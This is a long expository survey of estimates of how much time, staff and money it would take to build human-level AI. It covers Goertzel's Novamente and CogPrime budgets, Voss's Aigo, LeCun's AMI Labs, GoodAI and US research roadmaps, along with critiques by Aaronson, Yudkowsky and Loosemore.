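In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The Singularity is a hoped-for or feared point at which machines more intelligent than people make technology advance extremely fast, so the title refers to intelligence well beyond a toddler's and also beyond an adult's. In the talk published early in 2007, he thought Novamente might produce powerful AGI in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right".

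In his more detailed 2008 statement, Goertzel thought it reasonably likely that his design could lead to human-level AGI in three to ten years. He said that $10 million a year for a decade, or $100 million in total, would be ample to find out with reasonable certainty whether the design was adequate for human-level AGI. With great care and not too much bad luck, he thought the project might run at full speed on as little as $1.5 million a year and achieve "amazing results" in as little as three years. He also thought volunteers might reach the final goal without any money, though he considered this a particularly difficult path.

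A year later the figure was $3 million a year, with an 80% chance of success within ten years. Goertzel's undated *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc* estimates that a few million dollars would pay for a working prototype of an early-stage robot toddler in three to five years, provided that the money came without other obligations. It adds that hundreds of millions might produce a human adult-level system in the same time, if the project was run very effectively.

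| Date | What the effort would produce | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | powerful AGI | "enough funding" | 5 years |
| 2008 | human-level AGI | "adequate" funding | 3–10 years |
| 2008 | a reasonably certain verdict on the design | $10 million a year, $100 million in all | 10 years |
| 2008 | "amazing results" | $1.5 million a year, $4.5 million in all | as little as 3 years |
| 2009 | success, with a probability of 80% | $3 million a year, up to $30 million in all | within 10 years |
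| 2010 | toddler-level AGI | $5 million a year, $25 million in all | 5 years, perhaps 3 to 8 |
| Undated | a prototype robot toddler | a few million in all | 3–5 years |
| Undated | adult-level AGI | hundreds of millions in all | 3–5 years |

The time estimates in the table all fall between three and ten years, although the total budgets range from a few million dollars to hundreds of millions and the targets range from a promising prototype to an adult mind. This partly makes sense, because a larger budget pays for more people, who may be able to do a harder job in the same period. But more money would not obviously shorten the system's education, and Goertzel gave no calculation to explain why an adult mind should take no longer to develop than a toddler's.

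The difference between a few million dollars and $25 million is easier to explain. The FAQ's prototype only has to be impressive enough to attract a much larger round of funding, whereas the 2010 team was supposed to build the toddler properly. Hiring in Brazil or China would explain some of the remaining difference.

The funding condition also changed. In 2008 Goertzel recalled that every projection he had made for his own work had assumed adequate funding. Outsiders can roughly check that condition by finding out how much money arrived. "Everything went right" and "run very effectively" are harder to check, because the leader of a funded project that failed could always say, usually with some justification, that something had gone wrong or that somebody had managed it badly.

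Goertzel also forecast when AGI might arrive. In the 2007 talk he said computer scientists could quite possibly achieve powerful AGI by 2020 if there was a concerted effort to fund the area. He admitted that the date would seem arbitrary in the context of the talk, and remarked that 2020 had "a nice ring to it". He expected the alternative route, learning how the brain works and imitating it, to take until about 2040. The FAQ gives 2020 to 2035 as his best guess for human-level AGI without a massive injection of funds.

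### Why Goertzel thought it could be done

Goertzel bases his confidence on an explanation of what had held AI back. In *CogPrime Overview* he argues that general intelligence comes from structures that emerge across a system's whole store of knowledge, and that no single algorithm produces them. In his view, earlier attempts to combine several algorithms had combined them in the wrong way. The parts of a brain evolved together and fit closely, while AI's parts came from separate groups of researchers who worked from different theories and tuned their programs for different tasks. He therefore saw cognitive synergy as the missing ingredient, or "secret sauce", and believed that a team could supply it with existing technology.

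If Goertzel was right, general AI could be built from known kinds of components, designed to help one another, without waiting for a conceptual breakthrough. The staff needed for such a project could therefore be estimated. Lenat had similarly treated common sense as a matter of entering enough knowledge by hand. Goertzel's claim was more modest, because he acknowledged that the project would have to solve several research problems, each about the size of a PhD thesis. He thought his years of experience let him tell which problems of that size were tractable.

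In 2010 he argued that the whole should reach human-level AGI if all the parts worked more or less as expected, and that, according to the computer science of the time, they very probably would.

Goertzel had some evidence for the second step. By 2012, developers had combined PLN with a language-processing tool to generate biological hypotheses from medical abstracts, and had used MOSES to analyse biological, financial and marketing data. In 2007 and 2008, a version of OpenCog controlled virtual dogs that learned new behaviour by imitation and reward, explored on their own, and responded to simple commands and questions. Goertzel did not claim that their intelligence came close to a real dog's. Preliminary experiments with a small humanoid robot called Nao followed in 2009 and 2010, using what he called an extremely simplistic connection between OpenCog and the robot's perception and movement.

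The first step had much less support. MOSES can find patterns in financial data without any help from PLN, so its success there is little evidence that the two would help each other through difficulties in a preschool. *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*, by Goertzel, Ke and colleagues, describes its case as a qualitative argument. Goertzel broke the argument into fourteen claims and wrote that a reader who accepted them all should probably accept the approach as viable. Some are broad, such as the claim that an AGI needs several kinds of memory. Others commit the project to particular tools, such as the claim that MOSES is a good way to learn difficult programs. Sceptics object that nobody can estimate the cost of a design whose central mechanism is untested.

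Another reason for confidence was that Goertzel had been refining the design for about fourteen years by 2010. For many of those years he had no large team to manage, which he saw as an advantage because it gave him time to think. The full account, which he expected to appear in 2011, grew to two volumes, and the second, *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*, by Goertzel, Pennachin and Nil Geisweiller, came out in 2014. Years of thought can remove inconsistencies from a design, but they can't show how it behaves when it runs. The closest thing to a large trial had been Webmind, which ended with a prototype and a set of lessons. If all 45 of its researchers had worked for three years, they would have put in 135 person-years, compared with 165 in the new budget. To believe the 2010 estimate, a funder had to believe that the lessons from Webmind had made a large difference.

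Goertzel also said the project would not start from nothing, because his colleagues had already implemented perhaps 40% of CogPrime, depending on how one measured it. He cautioned that a partly built brain doesn't have a proportional share of a whole brain's abilities, and that, apart from the core infrastructure, Novamente's programmers had mostly built what paying customers needed. He had already described the Novamente system as "maybe 40 percent complete" in early 2007. The two designs are similar but not identical, and the later one may have contained more to build. Still, the estimate was the same after nearly four more years of work, so it is of little use for calculating how much remained.

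### Why a toddler

Goertzel chose a toddler as the target because he thought human childhood was an easily understood path to a roughly human-like adult mind. People would teach the system by example, reward, correction and explanation. Programmers would supply some initial rules and statistical tools for language, which the system would revise with experience, so it would not have to learn language entirely from scratch.

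Once the toddler existed, researchers could study it. Some might raise it into a fairly human-like adult, while others might combine it with specialised programs to make a mind far better than people at certain tasks. Goertzel thought that getting from the toddler to a machine capable of Nobel-prize science might not take very much longer, but he did not estimate how long. The $25 million covers only the work up to the toddler.

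The toddler was also meant to help raise money. Goertzel had talked to a fair number of people who could afford the project. Many respected it but wanted more confidence that it would succeed, and he understood why they lacked it. An investor who consulted a professor at the local university would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. One who read the futurist Ray Kurzweil would see it predicted for 2029 and decide not to think about it until about 2025. Few would read a 900-page book, and Goertzel conceded that even this did not prove the project would work.

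He concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration that would make people take AGI as seriously as the first satellite had made them take space flight. He thought a convincing virtual toddler would be enough, but he couldn't build one without the money it was meant to attract. In 2010 he had nearly certain funding for a handful of full-time people for two years, along with some graduate students at Xiamen University in China and whatever Novamente could spare from its commercial work.

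### His own doubts

Goertzel was open about his uncertainty. In the 2007 talk he said it was much easier to predict what would happen than when, and noted that Microsoft couldn't tell how long its next version of Windows would take. He called the computer-science route to AGI riskier than copying the brain, because "maybe we're not smart enough, maybe the designs we think of will fail". In 2010 he considered whether he was deluding himself and, after some self-examination, decided he probably wasn't. He also allowed that the universe might be so different from what anyone understands that no AGI could work on a digital computer.

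In 2008 he said that he had no mathematical proof that the design would reach human-level AGI and no rigorous calculation behind his time estimate. He wrote that his judgment might be mistaken, but that the mistake would not be a naive or stupid one. If his estimate were wrong by a factor of five, he would still consider the work roughly as worthwhile, but a factor of ten would make him seriously consider giving up the design for something else, such as brain scanning or quantum computing hardware.

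Multiplying Goertzel's three to ten years by five gives 15 to 50 years, and multiplying by ten gives 30 to 100. Few investors would put $25 million into a five-year project if they were told it might take 25. Goertzel could reasonably take a different view, since he cared more about reaching the goal than about the date. His time limit is also much harder to apply than the one in the 1985 Cyc plan, because it would start only when adequate funding arrived, whereas Cyc's had already started.

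## Other builders' estimates, from small companies to university roadmaps

Other people who want to build a mind out of cooperating parts have given both shorter and longer estimates than Goertzel's five years to reach the level of a toddler. The entrepreneur Peter Voss thinks that about sixty people could reach the level of a college graduate in eighteen months to two years. A group of American researchers thought in 2019 that a full theory of such systems would take well over twenty years. Others have described in detail how to build such a mind without estimating how long it would take.

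### Voss and the two missing ingredients

Voss took a business-software company from a garage to a stock-exchange listing in seven years. He then spent five years studying philosophy, psychology and AI, and founded his first AI company in 2001. In 2002 he, Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term "artificial general intelligence" as a book title. He now runs Aigo, which has twelve staff.

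Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, suggest that no project may ever have had both the right theory and enough money. Only a project with both could test this explanation, which fits almost any history. The failure of a well-funded project can be blamed on its theory, and the failure of a project with a good theory can be blamed on a lack of money.

Their longer answer, which is easier to check, is that very few AI researchers work directly on general intelligence. Academics are rewarded for papers and companies for impressive demonstrations. The usual benchmarks test specialised skill, so an early general system would do badly on them. They also describe a "Narrow AI trap", in which programmers under pressure for results work out the solution themselves and write it into the system, instead of building a system that can work it out.

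Voss has faced this problem more than once. In an interview, Boom Room's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, he says his first company spent about five years on a prototype and then sold automated telephone service to call centres. Its investors did not share his larger aim, and the company was sold. A second company spent another five years on development before its investors, too, wanted products. One customer, the 1-800-Flowers group, normally hired 3,000 temporary workers for Valentine's Day, and Voss says his system automated 90% of its chat support. But the system could not learn the job by reading the customer's manuals, so staff had to enter the business rules by hand, which cost several hundred thousand dollars.

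The trap also complicates the complaint about money. In *The Secret is Out*, his roadmap for the current project, Voss says the commercial versions have brought in more than $100 million in revenue. That is four times Goertzel's whole 2010 budget, but revenue is not profit, and it presumably paid mostly for the hand-written rules that Voss has since removed.

### The Aigo design and its 2023 test

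Voss disagrees with other designers of cognitive architectures as well as with the makers of language models. He and Jovanović think existing cognitive architectures are far too modular and lack a deep theory of learning. In CogPrime, for example, separate processes have to translate problems for one another. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Concepts is All You Need*, want to avoid this translation, so all of Aigo's processes work directly on one network of knowledge. The network serves as long-term memory, and its currently active parts also serve as short-term memory.

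The network stores each thing as a list of measurable features, such as a bouncing ball's frequency, height and speed. The system can compare these lists to group Rover with other dogs, and dogs with other animals, building more abstract concepts from simpler ones. The lists can grow, and the system can change them with every sentence it hears, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it.

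All this requires constant searching, so speed matters. In the company's own comparison, Aigo's network completed a million searches in under half a second, while Neo4j, a commercial graph database, took more than twelve minutes. That result supports building a custom store, but it doesn't show that the system can form good concepts.

The other published result is more relevant to the question. In August 2023 the company gave three systems 419 simple statements, some of which corrected earlier ones. For example, one statement might be that Tina wanted a dog and a cat, and the next that she wanted only the cat. The company then asked each system 737 questions. Aigo answered 88.89% correctly and Anthropic's Claude 2 answered 35.33%. OpenAI's GPT-4, in a version that could take in only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, scored below 1%, and Voss and Jovanović describe it as unable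 to perform the test.

The test suits Aigo's design, which is meant to absorb facts one at a time. Voss and Jovanović themselves recommend that outsiders write such tests, to reduce the risk of measuring what a system can do instead of what it should be able to do. The rival models are also three years old. Even if we accept the result, it shows good memory for simple statements, and most of the development plan concerns other abilities.

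In that plan, the developers first restore the vision and other senses that the commercial versions had dropped. They then add automatic concept formation, advanced language, action learning, and the ability to gather knowledge from several sources and check it. Voss and Jovanovic call the result "High School" level. The system would reach "Graduate" level with better vision, mouse control, a richer model of space and time, and stronger control over its own thinking, and full AGI with further improvement in independent learning. Voss and Jovanovic give the order of the steps but no staffing or cost estimates for any of them.

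### Fifty more people

Voss gave numbers later. In late 2024 he put the commercial business aside, and his team removed the hand-written rules from its latest engine. A little over a year into this effort, he reported that the system had roughly the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old, after less than ten person-years of work. He had identified tasks for about 50 more people and estimated that, together with the existing staff, they would reach the goal in 18 to 24 months.

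If all 50 started on the first day, the sum would be:

62 people × 1.5 to 2 years = 93 to 124 person-years

Voss does not give a price. At the $130,000 a year that Goertzel allowed in 2010, the labour would cost $12 million to $16 million. At double that rate, which may be closer to current American pay, it would cost $24 million to $32 million.

His target is much harder than Goertzel's. The system should run on a single ordinary computer and learn by itself any cognitive task that a smart, educated remote worker could learn, with no more help, time or training material than the person would need. Yet 93 to 124 person-years is less than the 165 Goertzel had budgeted for a toddler-level system.

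Part of the difference is scope, since Voss excludes the body. He and Jovanović point out that Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking did outstanding intellectual work with severely limited senses or movement, and they think a screen, keyboard and mouse would be enough for an AGI. Without a body, the project doesn't need the robotics and virtual-world teams, which make up ten of Goertzel's 33 people.

Voss's system is also educated differently from the one Goertzel planned to raise. About half of Voss's staff are what he calls AI psychologists, who write lessons and tests for each mental age. Once a lesson is written, the team can retrain the system from scratch in minutes to an hour or two, and check the new version against more than 20,000 lines of earlier tests. Writing the curriculum is the slow part, and extra staff can speed it up, whereas extra programmers would not obviously shorten the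 upbringing Goertzel planned.

Voss's figure of ten person-years for four years of mental age works out to 2.5 person-years for each. At that rate, the 18 years from four to a graduate's 22 would take 45 person-years, and he allows at least twice as many. That makes the plan look almost cautious, but only if each year of mental age takes about the same amount of work. Nobody knows whether the step from a child's reasoning to an engineer's takes twice as much work as the step from three to four or a thousand times as much. The ten person-years also exclude the two decades spent on the engine, and the roadmap includes no test scores for the claim that the system reasons like a child of three or four.

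Hiring is another weak point. Goertzel wanted about half his team to know the software already. Most of Voss's twelve have been on the project for eight years or more, but if he added fifty recruits, these veterans would make up less than a fifth of the staff. They would also have to train the rest during a schedule of only eighteen months or two years. Voss nevertheless describes the project as engineering, with no fundamental theoretical or technical issues left, and expects extra staff to solve the remaining problems.

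In the Boom Room interview, recorded about eighteen months after the change of course, Voss estimated that his system could reach college-graduate level in about eighteen months if he could raise money to enlarge the team. He was looking for a lead investor at the time. The estimate was no shorter than his earlier one, which is consistent with his condition, since he had not yet added the fifty people. He also believed the job could have been done twenty years earlier with a lot of money and effort.

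Faggella recalls similar estimates in *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, an older, undated interview from Voss's call-centre years. He says Voss mentioned 18 months and 3 years as possible times until nearly human-level AI had viable uses. Faggella did not treat either as a firm prediction, so it would be unfair to count them as missed deadlines. They show that Voss felt close to the goal long before his present design reached, by his own measure, the level of a four-year-old.

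### LeCun's modules

Yann LeCun shares Voss's low opinion of language models as a route to human-level intelligence, and Voss likes to quote him on it. LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping develop deep learning, and was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked how machines might learn as efficiently as animals and people, and how they might reason and plan.

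LeCun proposed six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world from the senses. The world model predicts what state would follow an imagined action. The cost module gives low scores to states the system should seek, and the actor proposes actions. A short-term memory holds past, present and predicted states with their scores. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* compares its job to executive control.

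Suppose a robot has to put a full cup on a shelf. The actor proposes a series of movements, *a*, and the world model predicts the state, *s*, after each one:

*s*(t+1) = world model(*s*(t), *a*(t))

The system then looks for the movements that make the total cost as small as possible:

total cost = C(*s*(1)) + C(*s*(2)) + … + C(*s*(T))

If the system first proposes swinging the arm quickly, the world model predicts a spill and the cost is high. LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in each movement would change the total cost. It revises the plan to slow the arm, predicts again and repeats this until the cost stops falling. Then it makes the first movement, observes the result and plans again. For familiar tasks, the actor can respond directly, without planning.

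The designers fix one part of the cost module, for example so that it always penalises damage to the robot. The other part, the critic, learns from the contents of memory to predict future costs, so the system doesn't have to simulate every consequence to the end.

LeCun designs the division of labour between modules by hand, as Soar's makers do, but nearly everything inside the modules is learned. Much of the cost would therefore come from training, especially training the world model, which has to learn from large amounts of video and other sensory data.

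The largest research problem is also in the world model. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that a program can assign a probability to every possible next word, because the number of words is finite, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. His remedy, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of the scene. For the cup, a good summary would keep its position and tilt and leave out the reflections on the water. The system has to learn the summary and the predictions together, and it can end up giving every scene the same summary, which makes its predictions perfect but useless. LeCun had been working on prediction from video for at least ten years before the comparable method succeeded with text, and he still considers video much harder.

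### A billion dollars and no timetable

The 2022 paper proposed research and did not offer to build a mind for a given sum. LeCun came closer to giving a date in January 2025, while he was still at Meta. ETCentric's *CES* reports him as saying that even if Meta's plan succeeded and met no obstacle, he did not expect human-level AI for five to six years, which means about 2030 or 2031 at the earliest. This is both a project estimate and a calendar forecast, because it depends on one laboratory's plan but LeCun gave it in answer to a question about when AGI would arrive. He did not estimate how long it would take if an obstacle turned up.

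LeCun left Meta at the end of that year to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. Fortune (2025) reported that he was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion before the company had launched. He got that valuation, and Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the first round at $1.03 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. This is about 41 times the amount Goertzel had asked for to build an AI with a toddler's abilities.

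The company has disclosed no product plans or timetable, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, an Arabic article relaying a TechCrunch report. The article also says that co-founder Michael Rabbat confirmed the company is still in the research and building stage. According to gentic.news' *LeCun's $1B Bet*, chief executive Alexandre LeBrun said world models could take years to get from theory to commercial use.

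LeCun avoids giving a short timeline because he thinks the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. He told Manyika that advanced machine intelligence is a scientific question that more engineering resources won't settle. Some outfits claimed that ten people working in secret would produce AGI within a few years, which he called "complete BS."

LeCun did not name Aigo, and his description only partly fits, since Voss has published an outline of his design and wants to hire fifty more people. But Voss says his project has left the research stage, while LeCun says the whole field is still in it, and they can't both be right. An independent test of the three-year-old claim would help decide between them. LeCun argues that publication matters because researchers tend to fool themselves when no outsider can check their work.

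LeCun and Voss also define success differently. LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised and no system could be good at everything. He uses "advanced machine intelligence" to mean the kind found in animals and people, which need not reach human level. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (The Korea Times, October 2026) quotes his yardsticks for what is missing: robots that can do what a ten-year-old can without training, and cars that can drive themselves anywhere, a skill teenagers pick up in a few hours of practice. Voss expects a finished Aigo to learn driving in about thirty hours, but he treats this as a result of general intelligence. For LeCun, understanding the physical world is most of the problem. A program that did every office job on a screen could therefore satisfy Voss's definition but fall short of LeCun's if it couldn't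 control a robot well enough to clear a table.

### GoodAI's list of skills

Marek Rosa, founder of the Czech company GoodAI, put $10 million he had made from video games into the search for general AI. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) define intelligence as the ability to acquire skills that narrow the search for solutions. For example, a newborn would almost certainly never find the way to an airport by trial and error, but a child who has learned to crawl, walk and open doors has far fewer possibilities left to try.

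GoodAI's roadmap is a partially ordered list of skills. Some skills have to come before others, as crawling usually comes before walking, but skills such as recognising faces and adding numbers can come in either order. This lets several groups work at once, and Rosa and Feyereisl hoped to share the problems among their own staff, universities and hobbyists. A planner can also use the ordering to find the longest chain of skills that have to follow one another, which limits how much time extra staff can save.

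Turning such a list into a schedule requires knowing how long each skill takes, which Rosa and Feyereisl did not claim to know. They called their framework an early, partly vague statement that they would refine as they went. They also expected each skill to make later ones easier to acquire, an effect that Lenat's 1985 plan for Cyc had relied on too. The total time depends heavily on how soon this effect begins, which can't be determined from a list of skills. Rosa was funding the work, so he did not need a date to persuade an investor, and the framework puts long-term research ahead of quick commercial use.

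### Roadmaps written by committees

In 2012 Sam Adams and eleven co-authors published *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. They included builders of several rival architectures and were unlikely to agree on a single route, so they proposed test scenarios that any design could attempt. In one, a system must learn video games it has not seen before. Others cover preschool, reading comprehension and ordinary schooling. In another, suggested by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must walk into an unfamiliar American house and make a cup of coffee.

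The joint paper gives no dates for its scenarios, although Goertzel co-wrote it less than two years after making his five-year bet. This is consistent, since the bet concerned his own design and a team he would choose, and a paper with twelve authors could hardly adopt it. But a reader of the joint paper alone would not have guessed how soon Goertzel thought the preschool stage could be reached.

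A larger group did give a timescale, in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019). The computer scientists Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman led the roadmap, which came out of workshops organised by two American computing bodies. One of its three main research areas was integrated intelligence, which includes the question of how to combine abilities that researchers have developed separately. The roadmap estimated that a full theory of this would take well over twenty years, which would put its completion after 2039, beyond the period the roadmap covered.

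The roadmap by Gil, Selman and their colleagues proposed national research centres funded for a decade, each supporting about 100 faculty members, 200 engineers and 500 students. If all 800 worked full-time, one centre would use 8,000 person-years over the decade, more than sixty times the upper figure for Voss's plan. Most of that work would go to other questions and to training students, so the two figures are not directly comparable. They still reflect a real difference of opinion, because Voss believes he already has the theory, while the roadmap requested money to find one.

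### Soar and ACT-R

The people who have worked with cognitive architectures the longest have mostly not given estimates. Laird's 2022 comparison of Soar and ACT-R, for example, does not estimate when general intelligence might be built or how much it would cost.

An estimated completion date would make little sense for ACT-R. Its users model how people do particular tasks and compare the models' speed and errors with those of human subjects. Each model that fits is a finished piece of work, and the study of the human mind has no set end point.

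Soar's developers want to build general agents, but their way of working gives them little reason to estimate how long that would take. Since the early 1980s they have extended the architecture piece by piece, adding long-term stores for facts and events and new kinds of learning when the existing design proved too limited. Research grants, many of them from American military agencies, have paid for agents that do a specified job, and researchers can report on that work without estimating when a complete mind will be built. Soar's history also gives some reason for caution about short schedules, since its developers are still adding parts after about forty years, with working software for nearly all of that time.

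### Finishing lines and funders

| Builder | What would count as finished | Who pays | Time given | Part of a request for money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voss, Aigo | software that can learn any job an educated remote worker can | customers and investors so far; seeking a new investor | 18–24 months after hiring about 50 people | yes |
| LeCun, AMI Labs | machines that understand and plan in the physical world | private investors, $1.03 billion | 5–6 years at best, said at Meta; none from AMI | no public date |
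| GoodAI | a human-level set of skills | its founder | none | no |
| Adams and co-authors | human-level performance across varied scenarios | no single project to fund | none | no |
| Gil, Selman and colleagues | a full theory of integrated intelligence | the US government, if it agreed | well over 20 years | yes |
| Soar and ACT-R | no fixed end | mainly research grants | none | no |

Funders seem to influence which kind of date a builder offers. Voss, and Goertzel in 2010, fit the explanation that builders name early dates because they need money. The 2019 roadmap was also a request for money, but there was every reason to stress in it how much work remained, because a government that funds research centres for a decade wants a problem that will last that long. LeCun raised far more than Voss or Goertzel ever asked for without publicly promising a date, which is easier for a Turing Award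 winner than for the head of a twelve-person company. Funders can't be the whole explanation, since Voss was already optimistic when he was selling telephone software.

The builders disagree most clearly about what kind of work is left. Voss sees a list of tasks that he can hand to new staff, so he can estimate the people and months needed. According to LeCun and the 2019 roadmap, some of the necessary ideas don't exist yet, and a builder who believes that can't calculate an estimate this way.

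## The objection that an untested design cannot be costed

Goertzel and Voss both see the remaining work as a list of tasks, so their schedules depend on the assumption that completing every task would produce a mind. This assumption is untested, because nobody outside the projects has confirmed that an integrated architecture has reached even a toddler's level. Technical sceptics mostly attack this assumption rather than the salaries and staff numbers.

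The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the simplest version of this objection in *The Singularity Is Far*. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but even the greatest of their predecessors could say almost nothing useful about how far away a proof was. Researchers asked how long human-level AI will take therefore learn to hedge and to look for an easier question that must be answered first.

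Goertzel could reply that his plan depended on solving several thesis-sized problems, not on a discovery, and that universities routinely schedule theses. The disagreement is about whether he had identified the right problems.

### Explaining a mind by pointing at people

In August 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, published *Dreams of AI Design*, a short essay on why people who design general minds find their own designs convincing. The institute was helping to fund OpenCog, but he and Goertzel did not work closely together.

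Yudkowsky complains that designers use their own minds to fill in whatever they haven't explained. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, and that people were calm and contemplative because their brains were large. By that theory, an engineer could make a computer more contemplative by cooling it. The theory is useless to the engineer because it can't be used to predict what a contemplative thing will do. The engineer can only imagine being contemplative and see what comes to mind. Saying that contemplation "emerges" from many neurons doesn't make such predictions possible either.

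He contrasts this with explanations that a programmer can use. One can say for ever that a chess program should make good moves, and that good moves are the ones likely to win. The program becomes possible only when somebody thinks of searching a tree of moves and replies, on the assumption that each side chooses what is best for itself. Similarly, one can say that evidence is whatever justifies a belief, or one can write down Bayes's theorem:

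P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

The theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E*, and a machine can calculate it without any feeling for what evidence is. Yudkowsky adds that even this is only a first step, since the theorem doesn't explain where the hypotheses come from.

He thought a design made of labelled boxes with arrows between them usually lacked such explanations. His advice to investors about anyone who promises an AI that will do something "just like humans" was "do not give them any venture capital". He said investors should ask what the program does and why it will work, without reference to people, because planes would fly just as well if birds had never existed.

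This criticism does not apply to much of CogPrime. PLN and MOSES are working programs, and a programmer can describe what either does with its input without mentioning people. The criticism applies more to the scene with the blocks. A reader sees at once that "car-man" is a better idea than most blends of two concepts, and may not notice that the program needs its own way to judge this. The claim that these programs will together develop the abilities of a toddler also rests partly on a comparison with human memory and childhood. LeCun's planning loop holds up better because its equations specify how the system chooses a movement, but its world model still has to be learned in training.

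In *Seq Rerun Dreams of AI Design*, a later discussion of the essay, a reader replied that investors would do better to tell builders to "Be Specific". A comparison with people can be a good target, such as a program that passes for human as often as the average person does in a stated version of Turing's test. That seems right, and it narrows Yudkowsky's objection to comparisons offered in place of a mechanism. The same reader was less encouraging about machines that learn like infants, because it is hard to check whether they are working as intended, which is also a problem for Goertzel's toddler.

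### Yudkowsky's own target dates

Yudkowsky had once planned a general AI himself. In October 1999 he posted *The next 100 months*, a hoped-for timeline in which the Singularity Institute, then not yet founded, would announce in July 2007 that it was testing an AI.

*The Plan to Singularity* (2000) was more detailed. Yudkowsky proposed to build a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, using each gain in intelligence to make the next. He set a target date of 2010 and preferred 2005, but said that this was not the most likely date. He feared that weapons based on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, might wipe out humanity, and 2010 was his guess at the deadline for building AI first. He did not base the date on an estimate of how long the work would take.

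He thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so volunteers would write the core as open-source software and a new industry would supply the rest. Companies would join because early versions would help programmers find bugs. By April 2001 he had added a note calling much of this obsolete. He now thought a private research team might be enough, largely because he understood seed AI better.

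In another statement from those years, he said he thought he would have a reasonable chance of finishing by 2005 if someone gave him $100 million a year. Goertzel's estimate also depended on funding, but in 2010 he asked for only a twentieth of that amount per year.

Yudkowsky gave up these plans after changing his mind in late 2002, as he describes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted a month after his essay on AI designs. Looking back at his 1997 proposals, he saw that they would have led to disaster, so far as they were coherent enough to lead to anything. He concluded that he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet." He writes that this was hard because people in the field respect a researcher who has code, or who says he is ready to write it once he is funded, much more than one who admits he isn't ready. He now tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or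 earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

His history shows how sure an intelligent person can be of an untested design. It is weaker evidence that such designs fail, because he stopped mainly over safety concerns and never built the system. Some AGI researchers doubted that more theory was the remedy. Commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, Shane Legg warned that anyone who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. Goertzel remarked that trying to understand a problem before building anything was just theoretical research, which many academics already did.

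### Loosemore and the behaviour of the whole

Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, distrusted designs for a different reason. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, a 2005 message to a mailing list, he argued that designers cannot be sure what a mind will do until they have built a complete version and let it develop in a real environment.

The argument starts from the claim that the only way to find out what a complex system will do as a whole is to run it. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a hundred years without working out every position in between. Loosemore thought that any mind would be complex because its components have memory, develop, differ as individuals, and affect one another nonlinearly, so that doubling a cause need not double its effect. He claimed that nobody understood any natural or engineered system whose components had all four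 properties.

This means that success with the parts of a system may not carry over to the whole. Reasoning rules might work well on a few tidy facts typed in by a programmer, but badly on a million untidy ones that the system has collected for itself. The team would then try adjusting the settings, but an early design decision can have effects that, as Loosemore put it, "no parameter adjustment in the world" will correct. He also suspected that a working mind might need a few mechanisms that make no sense in terms of concepts and goals, and that designers would therefore never think to include. If so, a project plan may omit necessary tasks without its author being able to tell.

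Goertzel also expected intelligence to emerge only from the nearly complete system, and he accepted much of this objection. But he did not accept that the design was therefore unlikely to work.

Programmers have a good answer to the broadest form of Loosemore's argument. They can't prove that a large ordinary program is correct by studying its parts either, so they test it, repair it and release it. Unpredictable behaviour doesn't have to stop a project, but it makes the end date uncertain, because nobody knows in advance how much repair the program will need. A schedule based on the design alone leaves out the time for those repairs.

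Loosemore's position is also hard to test. He thought a proof was impossible even in principle, and he expected that if he was right, researchers would never see clear evidence of it because they would blame every setback on unfinished work. He believed the first fifty years of AI looked exactly like this, but they would have looked much the same if the field's only problem had been a shortage of computing power.

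In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further and argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, because human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamic system and nobody can model such a system in a form that runs on a computer. If so, no budget would be large enough. But their conclusion follows only if a machine has to reproduce the brain to match it, and Yudkowsky's remark about planes and birds is a fair answer to that. At most, they have a case against exact models that use present mathematics.

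Yudkowsky and Loosemore proposed incompatible remedies, but on either view a five-year plan for a single untested design was premature. Yudkowsky wanted to understand intelligence in theory before writing code, and distrusted reasoning from human examples. Loosemore wanted researchers to stay close to the human design and run many experiments. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, he compares believers in Bayesian inference to astronomers who kept adding circles to Ptolemy's model of the planets, mistaking a formula that roughly describes a system for the mechanism inside it.

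### An argument on LessWrong

OpenCog's developers answered objections of this kind in 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Alexander Kruel's *Ben Goertzel on Charity* had reported that Goertzel would give a spare $100,000 to OpenCog, and readers argued in the comments about whether the project could succeed.

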